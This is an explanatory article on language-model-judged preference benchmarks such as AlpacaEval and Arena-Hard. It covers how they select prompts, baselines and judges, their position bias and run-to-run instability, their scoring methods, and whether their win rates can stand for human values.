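# Preference benchmarks judged by language models: what they measure and whether they capture human values

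## Background on judging chatbots by comparison

Preference benchmarks rank chatbots by comparing their answers. A person, or more often another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins over several hundred prompts. Developers use these scores to guide training and to present finished models, and researchers use them to show that a new training method works. Some researchers also treat a higher score as a sign that a model is better aligned with human values, which is a much larger claim and needs separate evidence.

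### Why open-ended answers need a comparison

Most older tests of language models have an answer key. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, the model answers with a letter, which a short program checks. Nobody can write such a key for a request like "compose a travel blog post about Hawaii", because thousands of different posts would be good answers. Older scores for translation and summarising measure how many phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and that method fails here for the same reason.

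Exams with an answer key also missed differences between models that users noticed at once. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, with Vicuna-13B, their version of it further trained on conversations. Both correctly answered a question about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect the money supply, so a multiple-choice exam would have given them the same mark. But when the user asked for three examples of how these purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

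A reader without an answer key can still say which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website that the same group launched in 2023 (later LMArena, now Arena), collects these preferences. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

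That is a lot of votes for a website, but very few for a developer who wants to compare new versions of a model every week. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and used GPT-4 in place of human voters, an idea they had already tried in a blog post earlier that year. They reasoned that companies had trained models like GPT-4 on human choices, so the models should have learned much of human taste. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A language model in this role is called a *judge*, and its decision on one pair of answers is a *verdict*. Verdicts are now very cheap. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) paid between $0.25 and $4.16 per thousand, depending on the judge.

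### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

MT-Bench appeared in the same 2023 paper. It has 80 hand-written questions, ten in each of eight categories, from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Papers that use MT-Bench mostly report an average score for single answers, so it is grouped with comparison benchmarks mainly because of its history.

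AlpacaEval, also from 2023, set the format that most later benchmarks follow. It has 805 instructions, with no follow-ups. For each one, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a *baseline answer* from a reference model that is the same for every test. The tested model's *win rate* is how often GPT-4 prefers its answer. A 2024 revision corrected for answer length because the judge tended to favor longer answers. Arena-Hard, also from 2024, uses 500 harder English prompts, selected automatically from Chatbot Arena conversations.

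Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard followed in 2025. It has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The hard prompts cover only coding (253) and mathematics (247), according to Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026). Another version, m-Arena-Hard, is a machine translation of the original Arena-Hard prompts into 23 languages.

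Each of these benchmarks came with its own code and, usually, a judge that only one company could run. Once the company withdraws that judge, nobody can reproduce the old scores. Lushtaku and colleagues cite the retirement of GPT-4o, which had judged several of the benchmarks, as one reason they built JudgeArena. The toolkit, released in August 2026, runs MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and m-Arena-Hard through one program, accepts almost any model as the judge and stores the settings of every run. By default, it asks the judge to score each of the two answers instead of giving a verdict on which is better, so its results do not match the original benchmarks' leaderboards.

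### Who still reports them in late 2026

Some developers of open models still report results on these benchmarks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the October report on a Swiss family of open models, lists AlpacaEval in its release tables under "Instruction Following and Chat". The Apertus team also used Arena-Hard during development to decide what to change next. The release tables omit Arena-Hard because its judge was unavailable for those runs, a problem that JudgeArena addresses.

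The same tables show why a developer might want an AlpacaEval score. It measures something other than exam knowledge, as was intended in 2023. EuroLLM, a 22-billion-parameter model, scores 70.7 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the 70.1 of Google's Gemma 4 31B, although it trails Gemma on MMLU by 69.0 to 90.5. Llama 3.3 70B has the opposite profile, with 87.6 on MMLU and only 49.8 on AlpacaEval.

NVIDIA, by contrast, published two chat model reports in 2026 without Arena-Hard scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) devotes most of its results to agents that write software, search the web or handle customer requests. Its only chat results are from IFBench and Multi-Challenge, which test following instructions and keeping track of a conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026), which covers a small conversational model, measures conversation with Multi-Challenge, two role-play tests,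 EQ-Bench and a test of brevity. Two reports from one company are only weak evidence of a trend.

Reflection, another developer of open models, built its own version. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), starting in November, people label new answers to 200–300 prompts every two weeks, with five annotators for each pair of answers. The company uses these labels to tune a judge, which then compares models against six others of varying strength on 455 open-ended prompts. Reflection uses the resulting ratings to check whether training for helpfulness is working.

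Outside the laboratories, people use the public benchmarks as a shared standard for comparing models. Lushtaku and colleagues ran recent open models through all of their benchmarks. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares current open models on versions of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval for Indian languages, and *RSI Arena* (2026) reports Arena-Hard and a similar test, WildBench, next to human ratings for ten newly trained models. Academic researchers who propose new ways of training models on preference data are probably the heaviest users. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard remain almost obligatory for them, and most of the talk of human values appears in their papers.

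### Preference, opinion and value

The words *preference*, *opinion* and *value* overlap in everyday speech. In this field, a preference is a choice between two answers. An opinion is a stance on a contested question. A value is a general priority, such as honesty or personal autonomy, that shapes what someone says across many questions.

Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether the law should allow assisted dying. One argues that it should, because a dying person has the right to decide how life ends. The other argues that it should not, because frail people may feel pressured to choose death for the sake of their families. If both answers are equally clear, accurate, polite and long, a judge asked to pick the clearer or more helpful one has no reason to prefer either. It may call a tie or choose on some other ground, perhaps a leaning of its own. If both chatbots instead argued for legalisation,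 one in tidy paragraphs and the other in a muddle, the judge would pick the tidy answer even though the two express the same opinion.

Neither case is evidence about values. To learn whether the first chatbot prioritizes autonomy, we would have to see what it says about other issues, such as compulsory vaccination, drug laws or a patient who refuses treatment. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses this idea of a value as something that holds steady. It contains 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from the sections of Wikipedia that deal with controversies. The prompts in each pair frame the same debate from opposing sides, and a judge checks whether a model keeps to one stance under both framings. This judge also reads two answers at a time, but both come from the same model, and it decides whether they agree rather than which is better.

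In this setting, opinions and values are attributes of the chatbot that wrote the answer, while a preference belongs to the judge that chose between answers. A *general preference score* is a single number for how often a model's answers win when no particular value is the criterion. The score therefore depends on both the model and the judge, and we can learn about the model from it only with some account of what the judge was responding to.

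### From a higher win rate to better values

The usual name for this problem is *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures the attribute people say it measures rather than something that merely correlates with it. A spelling test used to measure intelligence would give repeatable marks, and the marks would correlate somewhat with intelligence because schooling improves both, but it would still be a poor intelligence test. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply this vocabulary from the social sciences to model judges. In their account, reliability concerns random error, which makes results change from one run to the next, while validity concerns error that always pushes results in the same direction. They argue that research on judges has mostly examined reliability, and that where it did address validity, it mostly showed that judges' scores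 correlate with human ones. Such a correlation is evidence of validity, but it shows only that judges and people respond to similar things, not what those things are.

The inference at issue is that a model that wins more general preference comparisons than another is better aligned with human values. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) provide a clear example in *VPO*. They modify direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one, so that a lopsided vote counts for more than a narrow one. In their evaluation section, they write that measuring how well a model "aligns with human values" would ideally take human assessors. Because assessors are expensive, they use AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Their conclusion again refers to more accurate alignment with human values.

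Chehbouni and colleagues describe four levels at which a measurement can go wrong, and the VPO paper fits them neatly.

| Level | In the VPO paper |
|---|---|
| The broad concept | Human values |
| The working definition | Values "such as helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness" |
| The measure | GPT-4-Turbo chooses between two answers, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts among others |
| The score | A win rate against the model before preference training |

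The bottom of the table is reasonably well supported. Starting from LLaMA 7B, the vote-weighted method won 55.42% of its comparisons on the 805 prompts, against 32.66% for the standard method. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the gap was only about one percentage point, less than the paper's reported standard deviation. The link between the second level and the third is weaker. Choosing the better of two answers to ordinary requests measures helpfulness, but it measures honesty only when the judge detects a falsehood, and harmlessness only when the prompt offers some opportunity to do harm. The definition also omits many things that people would count among their values.

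The paper's example of a human preference is a Reddit thread about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, where a comment on how sugar balances the rich ingredients got 101 votes and "I always cut the sugar in half" got 15. Readers there had a real preference, and a chatbot that learned from it might well become more useful, but it is hard to see which value they were expressing beyond wanting a proper explanation.

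More recent work does something similar, though less openly. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first credit methods of this type with "aligning Large Language Models (LLMs) with human values". They then rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and a set of capability tests to show that their own method is better. They add a separate safety experiment, using data about helpful and harmless answers, which suggests that they did not expect AlpacaEval to cover safety. *VC-Soup* (2026) also takes higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, as evidence of better alignment with several values. Its inference is easier to defend because it reports a separate win rate for each value it names.

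The benchmarks do not require this reading, and other papers from 2026 describe the same two tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, quite differently. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls them "instruction-following" benchmarks, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses them to evaluate "conversational skills". *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) puts them under the heading of aligning models with human preferences. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) improve on the standard method on both tests and on MT-Bench, and conclude only that their model produces "more preferred responses". This conclusion is hard to fault because it very nearly restates what the judge did.

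Treating a judge's preferences as evidence of human values requires two further assumptions. The first is that the judge chooses as people would, which researchers have tested many times, with mixed results. The second is that people's choices between two answers reflect their values and not just which answer was clearer, fuller or more correct. The VPO paper supports the first assumption by pointing to the strong agreement between automatic evaluation and human judgment, but offers no argument for the second.

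## One comparison, from prompt to verdict

Both assumptions concern what a judge does with one pair of answers, which a single prompt from Arena-Hard 2.0 can illustrate. The prompt is a competitive-programming problem with three worked examples, so anyone can check a program by running it on them. Yorke tested programs from two OpenAI models this way. The one from o3-mini passed all three examples, and the one from GPT-4.1 mini failed all three. Few prompts in the benchmark allow such a check, and the judge can't do it even here, because it reads the programs without running them.

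### How a prompt gets into the benchmark

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe picking the first version's prompts from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything not in English. Software then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five. They then picked 250 of the remaining 500 or so topics at random and took two prompts from each.

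This filtering was meant to find prompts on which models differ, since almost any model can answer a prompt like "hi". When the researchers compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B, GPT-4's lead was larger on prompts with more points.

A programming puzzle scores well under this system. A question about whether the law should allow assisted dying would probably not reach six points, because it requires little technical accuracy and has no solution to implement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favor technical subjects in the selection. In version 2.0, all the hard prompts are about coding or mathematics.

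### The baseline answer

The judge compares GPT-4.1 mini's program only with o3-mini's, not with those of the other models on the leaderboard. The benchmark includes o3-mini's stored answers to all the hard prompts. For creative writing, the stored answers come from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A fixed baseline saves a lot of money. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) needed 173,250 comparisons per judge to match each of 22 models against every other on the 750 prompts, but only about 16,500 with one baseline. However, some comparisons with the baseline don't help us compare the tested models with each other. The strongest model in the set, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so if o3 were the baseline, those prompts would not distinguish the other models.

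They therefore counted how often two tested models got different verdicts against the same baseline. The share was 45% with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest of any model they tried. The makers of Arena-Hard 2.0 therefore seem to have made a good choice in using o3-mini as the baseline for the hard prompts. On the leaderboard reproduced in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, o3-mini ranks 12th. Its score is 50 by definition because it is the baseline, far from both o3 at 86.8 and Athene-V2-Chat at 14.3.

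### What the judge has to do

The default judge in the Arena-Hard 2.0 code is GPT-4.1, although the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. The judge receives the prompt and the two programs, labeled only as assistant A's and assistant B's answers, along with a page of instructions that Yorke reprints.

The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares both programs with that answer and looks for mistakes to correct. Next it assesses whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. A helpful answer responds correctly or follows the user's instructions, and if the prompt is ambiguous, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. Every part of a relevant answer bears on the question, and a concise answer is "clear and not verbose or excessive". The judge then assesses creativity and novelty where the prompt calls for them, and finally looks for important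 information that either answer left out.

The judge writes all this out and ends with one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Yorke's program records the last label in the text, in case the judge mentions others while reasoning.

Writing an answer first is a remedy for a weakness that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. GPT-4 could solve simple mathematics problems but was easily misled when shown a wrong solution. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. That number fell to 6 when it had to reason step by step and to 3 when it had a reference solution. Newer judges make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched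 the label in 96.4% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 75.1%.

None of these instructions names honesty, harm, fairness or any other value. A dishonest answer loses if the judge notices a factual mistake, and a harmful one if the judge considers it unhelpful.

In May 2026, GPT-4.1 followed these instructions for the programming problem and wrongly gave a decisive win to the program that fails all three examples. When Yorke repeated the comparison in August with the same instructions and programs, the other program won.

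### How the benchmarks differ

The other benchmarks follow the same outline with different parts. Lushtaku and colleagues list the original designs.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline answers | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 hand-written questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up | None for the usual score; GPT-3.5 Turbo in the version with pairs | GPT-4 | A mark from 1 to 10 for a single answer |
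| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions from five earlier datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | One letter for the better answer, weighted by its probability |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 500 hard prompts, mostly technical | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo | Five steps, in both orders |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 500 coding and mathematics prompts; 250 creative-writing prompts | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five steps, in both orders |

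AlpacaEval's judge outputs only a single letter, and the program looks up how probable each of the two letters was. If the judge gave 70% to the letter for the tested model, the model gets 0.7 of a win. AlpacaEval can therefore register a slight preference without a five-step scale, but its judge doesn't reason through the problem before choosing.

### Why the judge reads each pair twice

After its first verdict, the judge compares the two programs again in the opposite order. The reason is *position bias*, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4's choice was consistent for 65% of the pairs, but for another 30% it favored whichever answer came first. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favored the first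 answer for 75% of the pairs. Part of this was a bias toward the name "Assistant A", because the preference largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the assistants.

Having the judge read the pair in both orders cancels a steady position bias. The five verdicts can be scored from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favoring the tested model. If the judge prefers the tested model's answer by *d* steps and also favors whichever answer comes first by *b* steps, the verdict is *d* + *b* when the tested model comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second. The average is *d*. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a model wins only if the judge prefers its answer in both orders. Arena-Hard keeps both verdicts.

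The cancellation is imperfect because scores can't go past the ends of the scale. If an answer deserves a 2, the highest score, and the bias is one step, the judge gives it a 2 in one order and a 1 in the other, for an average of 1.5. A judge with a strong enough bias would pick the first answer every time, making every prompt a tie. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for long or heavily formatted answers, since an answer's length and formatting are the same in both orders.

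Position bias in current judges ranges from almost none to serious. Norman and colleagues measured how far one position's share of wins was from one half, so a gap of 0.125 means that one position won 62.5% of the time. On MT-Bench answers, the gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.053 for GPT-4.1, 0.083 for the newer GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most repeatable judges, scoring above 0.95 for agreement with themselves. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

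The size of the bias also depends on the material. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found a position bias of at most 0.04 in each of five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used machine-written summaries, there were 908 comparisons in which its choice depended on the order of the answers. It picked whichever answer came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent comparisons on the same material. A developer who wants to skip the second reading would need to test the judge on the kind of answers it will judge.

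Small models do worst when the order of the two answers is swapped. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to switch its verdict to match the new order in 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, and Llama 3 8B failed in 76.2%. Order may not explain all of these failures, since a judge can also change its verdict when the prompt is identical.

### Running the same judge again

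Developers usually run a judge at *temperature zero*, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. The same input should then give the same verdict, but on commercial servers it often does not. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists some likely causes without testing them. One is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping can alter how the computer rounds its sums. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

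Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9% of its verdicts on the first version of Arena-Hard, but about 40% on the prompts where its verdict changed at all. In a pilot test, the rate was the same whichever answer came first, so the inconsistency is separate from position bias.

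Yorke's experiment, from October 2026, compares this background instability with the effect of changing the judge's instructions. It uses the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 with one fixed pair of answers for each, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge is a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Yorke varied three parts of the instructions, which gives eight setups:

- The criteria are either Arena-Hard's own or a version that puts accuracy first, under which a correct answer beats a more helpful but less correct one.
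- The judge either reasons before its verdict or prints only the label.
- The prompt comes either with no introduction or with a sentence describing it as a coding task.

Yorke ran the default setup three times and the other seven setups twice each, for a total of 17 runs, all on the same day. Each run presented every pair to the judge in both orders. The average of the two verdicts decided the *outcome*: a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a win for o3-mini or a tie.

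| Difference from the default setup | Change in score (out of 100) | Outcomes that changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | 0.5 to 1.2 points | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini similar scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but about a fifth of the prompts had a different outcome between any two of those runs (first row).

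Most of the changed outcomes moved into or out of a tie. The judge switched winners between runs on only 2.0% of prompts. Averaging the two orders also causes some of the changes, because a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other average to half a step, which counts as a win. When Yorke counted these half steps as ties, the share of changed outcomes fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Both figures are far above Ayyagari's, partly because Yorke deliberately picked two models that score close to 50% against each other, so many prompts are close calls. Each outcome also depends on two verdicts, either of which can change. Yorke suspects that the reasoning matters most. In setups where the judge prints only a label, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% in setups with reasoning. That would fit the rounding explanation, because a judge that writes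 out its reasoning produces many more words, and a rerun can diverge at any of them. Changing less often does not make label-only verdicts better. Those setups dropped the instruction to solve the problem first, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

### Changing the instructions or the judge

About a fifth of outcomes change when the same setup is rerun, so a raw count of changes exaggerates the effect of new instructions. Yorke therefore subtracts the average rerun rate of the two setups from the share of outcomes that differ between them. With the accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% of outcomes differed and the rerun rates were 21.2% and 19.3%, which leaves 6.7 points. Reruns alone would be expected to produce three quarters of the changes. The instructions made a real difference on some prompts, but the score moved by less than half a point.

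Only 131 of 496 prompts (26.4%) kept the same outcome through all 17 runs. This figure overstates the instability, since each prompt had many chances to change and half of the setups produced unusually many ties. Still, it shows that few outcomes stay the same across all reasonable judge setups, at least for two closely matched models.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect than most changes of wording. In May 2026, Yorke ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once each with the default instructions. With Gemini, the score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes differed from GPT-4.1's, 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated its own judgments. With Claude, 35.0% of outcomes differed and the score fell by 3.97 points. The judges often disagreed with GPT-4.1 about the winner, and reversed it outright on 7.9% of prompts for Gemini and 8.5% for Claude. On a scale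 where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's agreement was 0.435 with Gemini, 0.549 with Claude and 0.763 with itself. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini ran with its internal reasoning switched off and each judge ran through different code.

Arena examined why two earlier judges, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, disagreed on the first version of Arena-Hard. Claude tended not to rate any answer as significantly better and treated small errors in code as minor, whereas GPT-4-Turbo marked answers down heavily for the same errors. The two also seemed to apply different standards to some coding questions. Claude chose the answer that would teach the user most, while GPT-4-Turbo chose the most practical one. Both standards are defensible readings of "helpful", and the instructions don't specify which to use.

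### Why the score holds still

The score barely moves because the changes go in both directions. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 of them toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. One full step changes a prompt's score by 25 points out of 100, and the average over 497 prompts by about a twentieth of a point. If all 105 prompts had moved one step toward GPT-4.1 mini, its score would have risen by more than five points. With 56 steps one way and 49 the other, the net change would be about a third of a point. The actual difference was 1.2 points because the steps varied in size and some prompts shifted a little without changing outcome.

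The changes are also most common on close calls. When the verdicts from the two orders averaged to an exact tie in a separate run, a rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes. It changed 33.8% when the average was half a step from a tie, and only about 5% when it was one and a half steps or more. So the clear wins, which do most to separate a good model from a poor one, rarely change. A comparison between two equally careful answers that take opposite sides on assisted dying would probably be a close call, where the outcome is least dependable.

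Yorke examined three prompts on which both answers passed the available checks and differed only in presentation. Across the judges and instructions, each prompt produced at least one win for GPT-4.1 mini, one for o3-mini and one tie.

Averaging steadies a model's score more than its rank. Yorke placed the three default runs among Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several nearby models were within about two points of it, so a one-point change moved it four places. Ayyagari found steadier rankings with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The same models stayed in the top places through ten runs, although models in the middle could still swap. Changing the judge again affected the results more than rerunning the same one. Of 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one, 12 held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro,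 but only 8 held for every judge that tested them.

### When a single verdict matters

A developer who wants to know which of two models is better overall can tolerate unstable verdicts if the models are more than a few points apart. Instability is a bigger problem when someone relies on individual verdicts. Yorke lists several such uses but hasn't tested them. A company may have a judge flag individual answers for safety review, but the contested cases that most need a dependable decision may be the ones that change on a second run. An engineer may look at which prompts a new version "lost" to the old one, but can't tell a real failure from the usual variation without rerunning the old version. If a contract requires a model to pass a certain share of prompts, the result depends on how the program treats ties and half steps.

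Yorke recommends running each setup at least twice and reporting both the score and the number of outcomes that changed between runs. That would reveal unstable verdicts, but not which of them are right. Whether a majority vote over several runs would help remains untested.

Training may be the most consequential use of these verdicts. Developers often use them as labels to train a *reward model* to score answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. If both answers are correct, a label favoring one may teach the reward model about little except presentation. For the programming problem, the label from May would have taught it to give the higher score to the program that does not work.

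## From verdicts to a score

Comparing GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 produces 1,000 verdicts, two for each prompt, which the leaderboard turns into one number. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it requires deciding how much a strong preference counts, whether to correct for answer length, and which model serves as the baseline. Any of these decisions can change which model comes out ahead.

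### Win rates, Bradley-Terry and Elo

The simplest score is the win rate, which is the average result over all prompts, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model with 270 wins, 60 ties and 170 losses on 500 prompts gets (270 + 30) / 500, or 60%. AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities in the same way. JudgeArena's judge marks each answer from 0 to 10, so the program first converts the two marks into a probability. Lushtaku and colleagues use a formula that counts a gap of two marks as 65% of a win and a gap of ten, the largest possible, as 95%.

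A plain win rate works well when every model faces the same opponent. On Chatbot Arena, the site pairs models at random, so one model may have met mostly strong opponents and another mostly weak ones. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

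P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. A program searches for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded results most probable.

The same formula gives the difference in strength for any win rate. Suppose A beats B in 64% of comparisons. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.575. Such small numbers are awkward to read, so leaderboards usually multiply them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) to get the Elo scale used in chess. A is then 100 points ahead of B. If B also beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C, and the model predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the differences matter, since adding 500 points to every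 score would leave the predictions unchanged.

Elo's method adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. The Arena team found this too noisy for ranking chatbots, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, and instead fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once.

For a benchmark with one baseline, Bradley-Terry changes the scale but not the ranking, because a higher win rate always means a higher strength. The ranking also stays the same if every model is compared with every other equally often. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) ranked eight summarizing systems by win rate and by Bradley-Terry strength, using four different judges. For each judge, the two scores agreed equally well with human ratings.

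### Weights and intervals

Arena-Hard also fits a Bradley-Terry model, but it gives strong verdicts more weight. An answer that the judge calls significantly better earns three wins, a slightly better one earns a single win, and a tie gives each side half. Suppose a model's 100 verdicts include 20 strong wins, 20 slight wins, 10 ties, 45 slight losses and 5 strong losses. Its plain win rate is 45%, but the weights give it 60 + 20 + 5 = 85 wins out of a possible 150, or 57%, which puts it ahead of the baseline instead of behind it.

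The weights favor a model that is sometimes much better over one that is often a little better. Users may well want this, but the weight of three is a convention. In Yorke's experiment, the weighted scores led to the same conclusions as equally spaced steps.

A different set of 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different score. Researchers usually estimate this variation with the *bootstrap*. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. It scores that set, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. For the model with a 60% win rate, this interval would run from about 56% to 64%. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own scoring and put GPT-4.1 mini at 48.0%, with a 90% interval of 46.3% to 50.3%.

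A confidence interval from bootstrapping over prompts reflects the chance selection of prompts and the random part of the judge's variation between runs. It leaves out the effect of anything that stays the same across prompts, including the choice of baseline and the judge's instructions. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied the parts of the first Arena-Hard separately and found that these two had the largest effects.

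The benchmarks are also rather small for the comparisons people make with them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered a model that does better than its rival on 55% of the prompts where the two get different verdicts against the baseline. Detecting this lead 80% of the time takes 617 such prompts. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750. A test that also uses the size of each preference would take about 930. If the model does better on 60% of the prompts with different verdicts, 251 to 341 prompts in total are enough.

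### Correcting for length

In March 2024, several small open models stood above GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and they tended to write much longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula but with extra terms:

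log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, as in the Elo example. The model term measures the tested model's quality relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by a function of the difference in length. This function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. After fitting all three, the program sets the length term to zero, calculates the chance of a win on each prompt and averages the results.

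A small invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. It leaves out the instruction term and records only whether an answer was longer (+1) or shorter (−1) than the baseline's.

| | Verbose model | Concise model |
|---|---|---|
| When its answer was longer | Won 240 of 400 (60%) | Won 65 of 100 (65%) |
| When its answer was shorter | Won 30 of 100 (30%) | Won 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Plain win rate | 54% | 49% |
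| Length-controlled win rate | 44.5% | 55.2% |

For the verbose model, 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41 and 30% to −0.85. The model term is their midpoint, −0.22, and the length coefficient is half the distance between them, 0.63. Setting length to zero leaves −0.22, which converts to 44.5%. The same steps give the concise model 55.2%. The concise model was better in both situations and had trailed only because it seldom wrote the longer answer.

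A simple average of the two rows would give almost the same result, 45% and 55%. Dubois and colleagues also tested that method but found it much easier to game.

On the leaderboard, the correction lowered the win rate of Snorkel-Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, from 34.9% to 30.0%. It raised the win rate of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,365 characters, from 23.6% to 38.1%. The correction also reduced how much a model could gain from being told to write longer answers. When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

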